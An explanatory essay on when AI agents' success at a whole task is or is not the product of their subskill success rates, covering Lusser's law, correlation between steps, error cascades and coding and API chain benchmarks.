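# When task success is not the product of subskill success rates: correlation, retries and alternative routes

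## The product model and how to measure sharpness

Most tasks worth automating need several abilities at once. Suppose an AI agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a command line or a browser) has to fix a bug in a program. It must reproduce the fault, find the cause, write a change that removes it and leave the rest of the program intact. Each of these abilities or steps is a subskill. The product model is the simplest account of how success at the whole depends on success at the parts. It multiplies the subskills' success rates:

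P = p1 · p2 · … · pn

P is the probability of completing the whole task, and p1 to pn are the success rates of its n subskills. If twenty subskills each work 80% of the time, P is about 1%. It rises to 36% when each works 95% of the time, and to 82% at 99%. The composite curve, which plots P against subskill success, therefore stays near zero until subskill success is high, then rises steeply.

The shape matters for forecasts of AI because a system could improve steadily for years at every part of a dangerous or valuable task while still failing at the whole task, and then go from useless to reliable in a short time. But *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that researchers could anticipate the jump if they had a valid list of the subskills and progress on each was predictable.

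### Four assumptions

Multiplying the success rates gives the right answer if four things hold.

1. The task needs every subskill. One failure anywhere spoils the result.
2. The subskills succeed independently. Learning that the agent found the cause of the bug does not change the odds that it writes a good patch.
3. Each subskill gets one attempt, and nothing repairs an error afterwards.
4. There is one route. If this set of subskills fails, no other set would have done the job.

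A plan can need all of its subskills without being the only route to success. For example, an agent may have two complete plans, each of which needs all of its own subskills, and succeed at the task if either plan works.

Published versions usually state two of the four assumptions and include the others implicitly. For example, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives that if each of N steps fails with probability ε, the chance of a correct answer is (1−ε)^N, which never exceeds e^(−εN). The proof assumes that steps fail independently and that the answer is right if and only if all N steps are right. The second assumption rules out both repairing a failed step and reaching the answer by another route.

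Each p in the formula is a marginal success rate, which is how often a subskill succeeds overall, regardless of whether the others do. Marginal rates alone do not determine the success rate of the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) shows this with two steps that each succeed half the time. The product of their rates is 1/4, but the true rate is 1/2 if the steps always succeed together and 0 if one succeeds exactly when the other fails.

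### From missiles to language models

Engineers know the formula as Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who worked on the German V-1 missile in the Second World War. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten V-1s all exploded on the launching pad or came down in the English Channel, although the builders had taken great care over the parts. In their account, Lusser came in as a consultant and quickly derived the product law, but other sources describe his role differently. The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*, by the journalist Reid Collins, says he engineered the missile himself, and *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* says he worked in its testing programme.

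Lusser later joined the American rocket programme at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, where he told Collins in the mid-1950s that "man can never go to the moon" because too much could go wrong. He died in January 1969, a few months before the moon landing. His multiplication was correct, so the error must lie in his inputs, perhaps the reliability of the parts or an assumption such as the absence of backups.

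The best-known recent use of the formula is an argument against language models, which write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) supposed that each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1−e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He wrote on his slide that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Another version of the slide, quoted by PPC Land, includes the words "assuming independence of errors", and LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview with Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman Podcast).

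Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that errors are equally likely at every position, independent of one another and impossible to recover from. Under these assumptions, the chance that a text is fully correct halves about every 70 tokens at a per-token error rate of 1%, and about every 700 at 0.1%. Language models do write correct texts longer than 70 tokens, so either the rate of fatal errors per token is far below 1% or at least one assumption is false. We can't determine which from the formula.

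The same arithmetic applies to steps of work. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses it for agents in business workflows, where 99% accuracy per step leaves a 36.6% chance of finishing 100 steps without an error, and a 0.004% chance for 1,000 steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula to calculate how long a task can be. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, it can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of having made no errors falls to s. With s at 50%, that is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Sinha and colleagues therefore emphasize that improving per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point can make tasks ten times as long feasible, whereas LeCun sees a limit on task length. Both readings follow from the same formula, and the choice between them depends on how fast p is still rising.

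### Twenty equal subskills

The running example is a task with 20 subskills, all equally reliable and all improving together. If each subskill succeeds with probability p, the composite success rate under the product model is p^20, so reaching a composite rate q requires p = q^(1/20). A composite rate of 10% requires p = 0.891, 50% requires p = 0.966, and 90% requires p = 0.995.

The 10–90 width is how far the input must move for composite success to rise from 10% to 90%, so a smaller width means a sharper curve. Here the width is 0.995 − 0.891, or about 0.10, compared with 0.80 for a task that consists of a single skill. By this measure, multiplication makes the curve nearly eight times as sharp. Adding subskills would sharpen it further without limit, since the width is close to 2.2/n for large n.

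(Equal subskills are a convenience. If one of them is stuck at zero, so is the product, however good the other nineteen are, and that is the starting point of the missing-piece argument for sudden jumps.)

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this kind of sharpness comes from the choice of metric. Earlier work had reported "emergent" abilities, absent in small models and suddenly present in large ones. But if a model gets each token right with probability p, and the metric requires all L tokens to be right, accuracy is roughly p^L, which looks abrupt even when p rises smoothly. The formula assumes that token errors are independent, which a footnote acknowledges is untrue while defending the formula as an approximation. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps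 became gradual improvements. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on the original all-or-nothing metric.

Partial credit is a good way to see progress early, but a bug fix with 19 of its 20 parts right may still leave a broken program, and the program's users care about P. Rescoring also doesn't remove every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that some discontinuities persist under continuous measures, for instance when training runs that differ only in their random seed fall into two separate groups. Such jumps would occur in a subskill's own curve, so multiplying subskill success rates cannot explain them.

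So the vertical axis can still show success on the whole task. The horizontal axis is harder to choose. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) plots the scores of 19 models against the logarithm of their training compute. Scores stay near zero up to about 2·10^25 operations and then surge. One group of questions ends in a simple division, which is hardly a new ability, and the paper suggests as an explanation that errors accumulate over the steps. This may well be right, but the product model gives a prediction about such a plot only if we know how p changes with training compute.

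### The same curve in log-odds

Plotting against p makes improvements near 100% look small. Going from 0.89 to 0.99, for example, removes ten out of every eleven errors but moves only 0.10 along the axis. Log-odds, defined as x = ln(p/(1−p)), correct for this. They are 0 for p = 50%, 2.20 for 90% and 4.60 for 99%, so the step from 90% to 99% is about as large as the step from 50% to 90%.

There is also some evidence that the log-odds of the best models' scores rise roughly linearly with time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks with one equation, in which a model's score is an S-shaped (logistic) function of its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. The log-odds of the score therefore rise linearly with capability. The fit used no dates, yet the estimated capability of the best models rose linearly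 with time, by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI, the research group behind much of that work, maintains a rescaled version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top scores on the index rose linearly by 14 points a year from September 2024, when "reasoning" training arrived, to mid-2026, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training.

This supports the axis but does not prove it. Ho and colleagues chose the S-curve because it was simple, and they grant that a single number cannot really capture a model's capability. A benchmark score is also not the success rate of one subskill. The pace changed in 2024, but that shortens the rise of single skills and composites by the same factor, so it does not affect the comparison between them.

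On the log-odds axis, the 20-subskill task reaches 10%, 50% and 90% success at x = 2.10, 3.34 and 5.24, so its 10%-to-90% width is 3.14. A single skill has a width of 4.39. The composite is therefore sharper by a factor of 1.4, compared with nearly eight on the p axis.

Adding subskills hardly helps. Solving the definition of x for p gives p = 1/(1+e^(−x)), so

p^n = (1+e^(−x))^(−n) = exp(−n·ln(1+e^(−x))).

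With many subskills, the interesting part of the curve lies where x is large. There e^(−x) is small and ln(1+e^(−x)) is nearly e^(−x), so

p^n ≈ exp(−n·e^(−x)) = exp(−e^(−(x − ln n))).

The number of subskills now only shifts the curve to the right by ln n, without changing its shape. Setting the expression equal to q gives x = ln n − ln(ln(1/q)). Subtracting the value of x at q = 10% from its value at q = 90% cancels ln n and leaves ln(ln 10 / ln(10/9)) = ln 21.85, or about 3.08. The exact width for n subskills, ln[(10^(1/n) − 1)/((10/9)^(1/n) − 1)], falls steadily towards this limit as n grows.

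| Subskills | p at 50% composite success | 10–90 width in p | Log-odds of p at 50% composite success | 10–90 width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0 | 4.39 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 3.69 |
| 5 | 0.871 | 0.35 | 1.91 | 3.31 |
| 20 | 0.966 | 0.10 | 3.34 | 3.14 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.022 | 4.97 | 3.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 0.0022 | 7.27 | 3.09 |

On this axis, the product mostly delays success. Suppose that log-odds rise steadily with time and that each subskill takes two years to go from 10% to 90%. The 20-subskill task makes the same rise in about 17 months, which is only somewhat faster. When every subskill succeeds half the time, the whole task succeeds about once in a million attempts, and it takes about 18 more months to reach 50%.

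The sharpening is uneven. A single skill needs 2.20 units of log-odds to go from 10% to 50% success and another 2.20 to reach 90%. With 20 subskills, the first increase takes 1.24 units and the second takes 1.90. Most of the sharpening is therefore in the lower half of the range, and a system that has just begun to succeed at a long task still has to make most of the improvement it needs to become reliable.

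In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) use the same mathematics to model learning. They trained small image generators on coloured shapes and watched them learn combinations missing from the training data. The ability to draw a small blue triangle appeared suddenly, late in training, once the generators had learned colour, the slowest ingredient. Their explanation assumes that each of n abilities has a fixed chance r of being learned at every time step, so the probability that all n have been learned by time t is (1−(1−r)^t)^n. They observe that the time needed grows only with the logarithm of n, which is the ln n shift again.

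They also describe the curves for larger n as much sharper, but this depends heavily on the choice of axis. For small r, the formula gives a 10–90 width of about 2.2/r time steps for one ability and 3.0/r for twenty, so on a linear time axis the composite climbs more slowly than its parts. The composite may look sudden because it stays low for longer before climbing. With twenty abilities, it reaches 10% only after about 2.2/r time steps, compared with about 0.1/r for a single ability.

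A failed assumption may therefore change the width in p, the width in log-odds, the delay, or some combination of these, so every later result includes both widths. For 20 subskills, the baseline widths are 0.10 in p and 3.14 in log-odds.

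## Subskills that succeed or fail together

A task's subskills are rarely independent. A clear bug report makes a fault easier to reproduce and its cause easier to find, while tangled code makes both harder. Subskills are positively correlated if they succeed or fail together more often than they would if they were independent, and negatively correlated if they do so less often.

Coin tosses can model the earlier example of two steps that each succeed half the time. If both steps succeed when the same toss lands heads, the joint success rate is 1/2. If each step depends on its own separate toss, the rate is 1/4. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails of the same toss, the rate is 0.

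For any two steps, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives the formula

P = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2)).

Here ρ is the correlation coefficient, which is 0 under independence and lies between −1 and 1. The three coin arrangements have ρ = 1, 0 and −1.

### What the success rates alone can settle

For n subskills, the marginal success rates confine P to a range:

max(0, p1 + … + pn − (n−1)) ≤ P ≤ the smallest of p1, …, pn.

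The upper limit holds because the task cannot succeed more often than its least reliable subskill. P reaches this limit if the failures are nested, meaning that whenever a subskill fails, every less reliable one fails too. The lower limit holds because the chance that at least one subskill fails cannot exceed the sum of the failure rates. P reaches that limit if no two subskills fail in the same run, because each failure then spoils a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

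With 20 subskills at 95% each, the task success rate P can be anywhere from 0 to 95%, and the product model gives 36%. With 20 subskills at 99% each, the range is 80% to 99% and the product is 82%. When errors are rare, the product lies near the bottom of the range, so correlation can raise success well above the product but lower it only slightly.

At the upper limit, a task's composite curve is the curve of its least reliable subskill, so improving any other subskill does not raise the task's success rate. If all 20 subskills are equally reliable, P equals p, and the composite curve rises no later and no more steeply than the curve for a single skill. Its 10–90 width is 0.80 in p and 4.39 in log-odds, compared with 0.10 and 3.14 under independence.

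The lower limit gives an even sharper curve than the product. P stays at zero until p reaches 0.95, then rises in a straight line, passing 10% at p = 0.955 and 90% at p = 0.995. The distance between those two points is 0.04 in p and 2.24 in log-odds. Real tasks probably never reach this limit, but subskills that compete for a fixed budget could be negatively correlated. For example, an agent that spends most of its time finding the cause of a bug has less time left to test the patch.

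### The association theorem

*A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1966) gives a condition, called association, under which the true success rate is at least the product of the subskill success rates. Let Xi = 1 if subskill i works and 0 if it fails. The variables X1, …, Xn are associated if every two non-decreasing functions of them have a covariance of at least zero. A function is non-decreasing if it never falls when one of the variables rises, and the covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Independent variables are associated, and so are variables that always rise and fall together.

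For associated subskills, Esary, Proschan and Walkup proved two inequalities:

P(all work) ≥ p1·p2·…·pn

P(all fail) ≥ (1−p1)(1−p2)…(1−pn)

When subskills tend to succeed or fail together, the product model understates success on a task that needs every subskill. If any one of several subskills would be enough, the formula that assumes independence overstates success, because the subskills all fail together more often than it allows.

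The proof for two subskills is short. X1·X2 equals 1 only if both work, so the covariance of X1 and X2 is P(both work) − p1·p2. If the covariance is at least zero, then P(both work) ≥ p1·p2, which is the first inequality. For the second, add the two success rates and subtract the overlap:

P(at least one works) = p1 + p2 − P(both work) ≤ p1 + p2 − p1·p2 = 1 − (1−p1)(1−p2).

The chance that both fail is therefore at least (1−p1)(1−p2). For more subskills, the product X2·X3·…·Xn is also a non-decreasing function, so its covariance with X1 is at least zero. This means the chance that all n subskills succeed is at least p1 times the chance that the other n−1 all succeed. Repeating the step for the remaining subskills shows that the chance that all n succeed is at least p1·p2·…·pn.

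In an example from Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, an agent holds two beliefs about its teammates, each wrong 20% of the time. If the task fails when either belief is wrong, the failure rate is 36% with independent errors and 20% with errors that always occur together. If the task fails only when both beliefs are wrong, the failure rate rises from 4% to 20%. This correlation therefore makes a chain of required steps more reliable and a system of backups less reliable. Most real systems combine the two, and *STK3405*, Huseby and Dahl's lecture notes at the University of Oslo, concludes that for an arbitrary structure one cannot say in advance whether falsely assuming independence will overestimate or underestimate reliability.

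For two subskills, association is equivalent to positive correlation, but for three it is a stronger condition than positive correlation between every pair. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, constructs two three-step tasks in which each step succeeds half the time and every pair of steps has a correlation of 0.08. In one task, all three steps succeed in 27% of runs, exactly one succeeds in 69%, and none does in 4%. In the other, all three succeed in 4% of runs, exactly two succeed in 69%, and none does in 27%. Independence would give 12.5% for complete success, so tasks with the same step success rates and pairwise correlations can succeed either more or less often than the product of those rates.

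It is usually easier to argue for association from the causes of the outcomes than to test for it. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) includes the result that non-decreasing functions of independent variables are always associated. Subskill outcomes are therefore associated if independent background causes, such as the clarity of the bug report, the quality of the code and luck at each step, determine them, and each cause pushes every subskill it affects in the same direction. The argument fails if a cause helps one subskill and harms another. For example, a very long log file might help an agent find a bug but leave less room in its context for the patch.

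### When some runs are easier than others

Li measured the correlation between two stages of a system that detects attacks on computer networks. A language model first classified the traffic and then identified the variant of the attack. Across six models and two datasets, the correlation between failures at the two stages averaged 0.30. It was about as strong when different models handled the two stages, so the shared factor was the difficulty of the case and not some quirk of one model. (In an earlier version of the system, the second label was just a new name for the first, and the measured correlation was close to 1. A list of subskills can contain the same subskill twice in this way, and multiplying then counts one failure rate twice.)

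A simple model captures this kind of dependence. Suppose each subskill in a run succeeds independently with probability θ, where θ varies between runs and is high for easy cases and low for hard ones. A run with n subskills then succeeds completely with probability θ^n, and the overall success rate is the average of θ^n over all runs.

A convenient choice for the spread of θ is the beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its mean is p = a/(a+b), which is the marginal success rate of every subskill. The correlation between any two subskills is ρ = 1/(a+b+1). Averaging θ^n gives

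P = [a/(a+b)] · [(a+1)/(a+b+1)] · … · [(a+n−1)/(a+b+n−1)].

If p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, then a = 8.1 and b = 0.9. With 20 subskills, P is about 33%, nearly three times the 12% under independence, even though the correlation is only 0.1.

The gap widens on longer tasks. With 40 subskills, P is 20%, compared with 1.5% under independence, and with 100 it is about 10%, compared with 0.003%. For large n, P falls in proportion to n^(−b), here n^(−0.9), rather than exponentially, because long tasks succeed mainly in runs where θ is very close to 1. To have a reasonable chance of completing a task with n subskills, a run needs a failure rate of roughly 1/n or less per subskill, and the share of runs with such a low failure rate shrinks only as a power of n.

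*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) derives the general form of this model, with any distribution of the shared factor, and gets the direction of the effect right. But it also claims that success still falls exponentially with length unless some share of runs has no risk of failure. The beta model is a counterexample, since θ equals exactly 1 with probability zero, yet success falls as a power law. Success does fall exponentially if θ always stays below some ceiling under 1, for instance because even the easiest case carries a 1% risk of failure at every step.

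The average correlation is not enough to calculate P either. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models teams of agents with a different shared factor. With probability ρ, all agents are right or wrong together, and otherwise they are independent. If subskills behaved like this, P would be ρ·p + (1−ρ)·p^n. With the same p = 0.9, ρ = 0.1 and n = 20, that is about 20%, not 33%. On very long tasks, P would level off at 9%, because in 9% of runs all the subskills would succeed together, however many there were.

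To see what correlation does to the composite curve, hold ρ fixed in the beta model and let p rise. For 20 subskills the results are:

| Correlation | p at 10% composite success | p at 50% | p at 90% | 10–90 width in p | Log-odds of p at 50% | 10–90 width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 | 0.966 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 3.34 | 3.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.802 | 0.938 | 0.990 | 0.19 | 2.71 | 3.23 |
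| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.816 | 0.971 | 0.52 | 1.49 | 3.69 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.80 | 0 | 4.39 |

A correlation of 0.1 between subskills nearly doubles the width of the composite's rise in p but adds only 3% to its width in log-odds. In log-odds, moderate correlation mainly shortens the composite's delay behind the subskills. Suppose again that each subskill takes two years to go from 10% to 90%. With a correlation of 0.1, the composite reaches 50% about 15 months after the subskills do and takes about 18 months to rise from 10% to 90%. Without correlation, these figures are about 18 and 17 months.

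The algebra explains why. Write ε = 1−p for the failure rate of a subskill and s = a+b, which equals 1/ρ − 1. Each factor in the formula for P is then 1 − ε·s/(s+k), with k running from 0 to n−1. When ε is small,

P ≈ exp(−ε·m), where m = s/s + s/(s+1) + … + s/(s+n−1).

Under independence the approximation is exp(−ε·n), so m acts as an effective number of independent subskills. At a correlation of 0.1, 20 subskills are equivalent to about 11 independent ones, and 1,000 are equivalent to about 43. The curve for 1,000 subskills then reaches 50% at log-odds of about 4.1 instead of 7.27, which is about 17 months earlier at the same pace of progress. Replacing n with m shifts the curve but barely changes its shape.

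All of this assumes that the correlation stays the same as the subskills improve, which may not be true. If ρ rose from 0.1 to 0.5 while composite success went from 10% to 90%, the widths would be 0.17 in p and only 2.11 in log-odds, making the curve sharper on the log-odds axis than under independence. There is a hint of such a rise in Beaumaster and Schrater, who had three copies of a model observe the same teammate. A single copy's error rate fell from 32% with GPT-5.4-mini to 11% with Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that all three copies erred fell only from 16% to 9%. This is weak evidence about a chain, because copies that judge the same thing are not different subskills.

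### Why some papers have the sign reversed

Several recent papers state that positive correlation makes complete success less likely. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. They used the product model to calculate the chance that a whole solution is correct, and treated the result as an upper bound because positive correlations "can only reduce the actual success rate".

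Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, go further and derive a formula. For T steps that each fail with probability ε, they claim that

P ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T−1)/2).

Their ρ is not the usual correlation coefficient. They define it by setting the covariance between two failures equal to ρε².

Two steps are enough to test the claim. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the chance that both steps fail is ε² + ρε² = 0.02, so the chance that at least one fails is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.18. True joint success is 0.82, which is above the supposed upper bound of exp(−0.21) = 0.811. Independence gives 0.81, so correlation has raised success slightly, as the association theorem implies. The error is much larger when correlation is stronger. If the two steps always fail together, ρ is 9 in these units, true success is 0.90 and the supposed bound is 0.748.

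The derivation starts from a correct observation, that positive correlation increases the variance of the number of failed steps. But the average number of failures stays at εT, so a larger variance means more runs with many failures and also more with none. In the example with ρ = 1, the share of runs with exactly one failure drops from 18% to 16%. Half of the difference goes to runs with two failures and half to runs with none.

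Khanal and colleagues also write that correlation makes the chance of failure grow exponentially with the number of steps. That cannot be right for long tasks, because the chance that at least one step fails never exceeds εT, whatever the correlation. They conclude that developers should prioritize reducing the correlation between errors over reducing ε alone, but at a fixed ε, less correlation would make flawless runs rarer. Their measurements of how agents do on longer tasks may still be sound, but positive correlation at fixed success rates cannot explain a decline faster than the product model predicts.

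### Errors that cause later errors

Both papers seem to describe a different effect. Mannem and colleagues describe an error that makes the next step harder, and Khanal and colleagues write that a confused agent tends to stay confused. This does happen, and it produces positive correlation. But it also lowers the marginal success rates of the later steps, so it is not a change in correlation with those rates held fixed.

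The chain rule of probability separates the two effects:

P = P(step 1 works) · P(step 2 works, given that step 1 worked) · P(step 3 works, given that steps 1 and 2 worked) · …

This product is exact for any kind of dependence. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write it using the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. P is then the product of one minus the hazard rate at each step. Each factor assumes no errors up to that point, so the formula does not depend on what an agent does after an error. Errors that cause later errors therefore cannot change the chance of a run with no errors.

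For example, suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of steps as long as it has made no mistake, and at 50% of steps after its first mistake. The chance that it succeeds at both steps of a two-step task is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the same as if mistakes had no effect on later steps. But the marginal success rate of the second step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. Multiplying the two steps' marginal rates gives 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.774, which is lower than the true 0.81.

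Over 20 steps, a flawless run has a 12% chance. The marginal success rate falls from 90% at the first step to 55% at the twentieth, because by then most runs already contain a mistake. Multiplying the 20 marginal rates gives 0.03%, which is about 400 times too low.

The product model's accuracy therefore depends on how the tester measures subskill success. If the tester starts the agent from a correct state at every step, the success rate is 90% and the product model gives the right answer for flawless runs. If the tester counts successes at each step of complete runs, the rates already include the damage from earlier mistakes, and multiplying them counts this damage again. The product can't overestimate the rate of flawless runs as long as success at each step is positively correlated with success at all earlier steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that if multiplying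 an agent's stated confidence at each step gives a forecast that is far too optimistic, positive correlation alone cannot be responsible. The confidence values may be too high.

Shared difficulty makes the factors in the chain rule rise from step to step. In the beta model with p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, the first factor is 0.900, the second is 0.910, and the twentieth is 0.968. They rise because a run without errors is evidence that the case is easy, not because the agent improves. When mistakes only cause further mistakes, the factors stay at 0.9. In principle, runs that are still free of errors are therefore enough to tell the two mechanisms apart, provided that the later steps are no easier or harder than the earlier ones.

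A lower success rate after a failure doesn't show whether the failure caused later ones or the task was hard to begin with. In results collected by Wang and colleagues, edits by SWE-agent, a coding agent running on GPT-4, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edits may have confused the agent, but Wang and colleagues caution that task difficulty may account for part of such gaps. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to introduce the errors themselves. Sinha and colleagues put wrong outputs into a model's history and found that its later accuracy fell, so at least some errors do cause others.

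Such errors affect runs that have already gone wrong. If the task requires a run without mistakes, those runs fail anyway, and the composite curve keeps its widths of 0.10 and 3.14 when p is measured from a correct starting state. If the agent could still have repaired the first mistake, later mistakes make the repair less likely.

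## Do the failures of AI agents multiply along a chain?

A fair test of the product model measures the same steps alone and in a chain. An agent attempting a step alone has to start from a correct state, and the grader has to check every step of the chain. If a chain of 20 steps can pass when only seven of them work, its success rate will be higher than the product of all 20 steps' success rates, even if failures are independent.

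The success rates also have to be measured separately for each model and each environment. Suppose one model succeeds at 99% of steps and another at 90%, and each model's steps fail independently of one another. The models complete 82% and 12% of 20-step chains, or 47% on average. But raising their average step rate of 94.5% to the 20th power gives only 32%, so pooling the two models creates a 15-point gap even though neither model's steps are correlated.

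Five sets of measurements from 2026 are relevant to the question, but none meets all of these conditions. Much of their disagreement comes from the conditions they don't meet.

### API chains that beat the product

The largest gap between prediction and result comes from *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026). The team works at Postman, which makes tools for APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. They used language models to generate 13 simulated environments, or "worlds", each with up to 20 subtasks in sequence. Each subtask starts from the state left by a successful run of the previous one. It opens with a failed API call that the agent has to diagnose, such as one rejected because an access token has expired.

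Every subtask also exists as a stand-alone task, so the benchmark has 241 single tasks and 226 chains. Each of nineteen models attempted every task and chain five times. To pass, a run usually has to obtain a planted value that only the correct calls return, and its final answer has to match the reference field by field.

In the nine worlds that Wan and colleagues consider clean, the models passed 92.9% of single subtasks and 74.4% of 20-subtask chains, compared with the 41.4% that the product model predicts for those chains. For chains of two subtasks, the prediction is within 0.1 percentage points of the result, although larger differences in individual worlds cancel out. Wan and colleagues calculated the product separately for each model and world. Raising the overall 92.9% to the 20th power would instead give 23%.

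They offer two explanations for the 33-point gap. The grader checks only the final subtask and the earlier steps it depends on, so a run can skip some subtasks and still pass. They also suggest that competence is correlated within a session, meaning a model that handles a world's early subtasks tends to handle the later ones.

The headline numbers fit either explanation. A product of 41.4% over 20 subtasks corresponds to a success rate of about 95.7% for each. At that rate, seven independent subtasks would all succeed 74% of the time, and 20 subtasks with a correlation of 0.25 in the beta model would all succeed 75% of the time. The composite curves are also similar, with 10–90 widths of 0.27 in p and 3.25 in log-odds for the seven independent subtasks, and 0.31 and 3.37 for the 20 correlated ones. Only a task that really needs all 20 steps would distinguish the two explanations.

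Other details also suggest selective grading. The instruction for a chain states a single goal, built around the final subtask, and the worlds were designed with few dependencies between subtasks. The median successful run on a clean 20-subtask chain made only 14 tool calls, so it almost certainly did not complete all 20 subtasks.

Correlation also can't explain much. The product already accounts for differences in difficulty between worlds, so the only remaining source of correlation is variation between a model's repeated attempts at the same chain. This variation was small for the strongest models, whose share of tasks passed on all five attempts was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their average pass rate. If a model always fails a subtask in isolation but completes a chain that includes it, correlation can't be the reason. The model must have avoided the subtask or found it easier in context.

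### The chains that no model passed

The word "clean" needs qualifying because all 19 models failed all five attempts on 18 of the 226 chains. Wan and colleagues found that the graders for these 18 chains check intermediate steps that the instruction does not mention. A reference solution passes each grader, so the chains are solvable, but Wan and colleagues do not settle whether the models lacked the ability or the instruction left out something they needed.

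Seventeen of the 18 chains come from the two worlds where the graders enforce earlier steps most strictly. Excluding them is reasonable if the instructions are at fault, but it also removes the chains that come closest to requiring every step. On those chains, the product model, if anything, overestimated success.

With the two excluded worlds added back, success on 20-subtask chains falls to 60.9%, which is still above the product. Even if the product model had predicted 100% for both of those worlds, its average over all eleven worlds would be only 52%.

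A more serious limitation is the small number of worlds. Two of the nine clean worlds account for about 170 of the 219 failed runs. In the other seven, the models completed about 92% of 20-subtask chains, roughly their success rate on single subtasks. Most failures in the two difficult worlds came at the end, when the agent had brought the system into the correct state but then gave a wrong or incomplete answer. The 74.4% figure therefore averages two very different groups, and a different sample of nine worlds could easily have changed it by ten points or more.

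Correlation may account for some of the 33 points, but the results don't show that it accounts for most of them. A better prediction would multiply only the success rates of the subtasks that each chain's grader checks.

### Coding chains in which every request counts

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests for changes to the code. Ten coding agents worked through the chains. Each request started a new conversation, but the agent worked on the code it had left after the previous request. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, and the agent never learned the result.

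Under the strict criterion, every request has to pass its own tests when the agent submits it, and no test that has passed may later fail. The agents met this criterion in just under 40% of attempts. They did better on a looser criterion that applies only to the state of the code after request 20, because they had sometimes repaired earlier mistakes by then.

The hazard rate, the chance that a model with no failures so far fails the next request, was fairly steady. Between the first five requests and the last five, it rose from 1.9% to 3.5% per request for Claude Opus 5.5, from 5.1% to 5.4% for Kimi K3, and from 3.3% to 6.7% for GPT-6 Astra. If h is a model's average hazard rate, (1−h)^20 is within 3 percentage points of its strict completion rate for all ten models.

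This agreement is weaker evidence for the product model than it looks. Cuadron and Gupta measured h inside the chains, among runs that had not yet failed. The chain rule guarantees that success rates measured this way multiply to the success rate of the whole chain, whether or not the steps are independent. The fit shows only that the hazard rate was roughly constant.

A constant hazard rate is still informative, because shared difficulty should make it fall. In the beta model with a correlation of 0.1, a hazard rate of 4% at the first request drops to 1.3% by the twentieth. In BOBA, no model had a lower hazard rate in the last quarter of the chain than in the first. Later requests may have been harder, or there may have been more existing code to break, and either could hide a fall. (In 31% to 45% of the chains with a failure, depending on the model, the first failure was a broken test that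 had passed before.)

Success rates on single requests allow a more direct comparison. Starting from the developers' own code, the ten agents completed 93% to 97% of requests. Raising each agent's rate to the 20th power gives a predicted average of 33%, about 7 points below the strict completion rate. Eight of the ten agents did better than predicted, while Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly worse. The single-request rates are averages over many projects, so differences in project difficulty could explain the gap.

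### Hard steps and hard chains

In BOBA, different models largely found the same chains difficult. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed on 44 of the 280 chains and all ten succeeded on 46. If the agents had failed independently, the expected number of chains in each group would have been below one.

The positions of the failures explain how this can be true when the hazard rate is steady. When two agents both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures were on the same request 45% of the time, compared with the 5% expected if the positions were unrelated. So the difficulty lies mostly in particular requests rather than in whole chains. The beta model instead assumes that a single success rate θ applies to every step of a run.

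If hard requests are scattered more or less at random, success on one request barely helps predict success on the next. Steps then behave almost independently across the whole collection of chains, even though the outcome of any one chain is quite predictable. So the fact that different models tend to succeed or fail on the same steps is not evidence that the steps within a chain are correlated, and only correlation between steps raises the chain success rate above the product of the step success rates.

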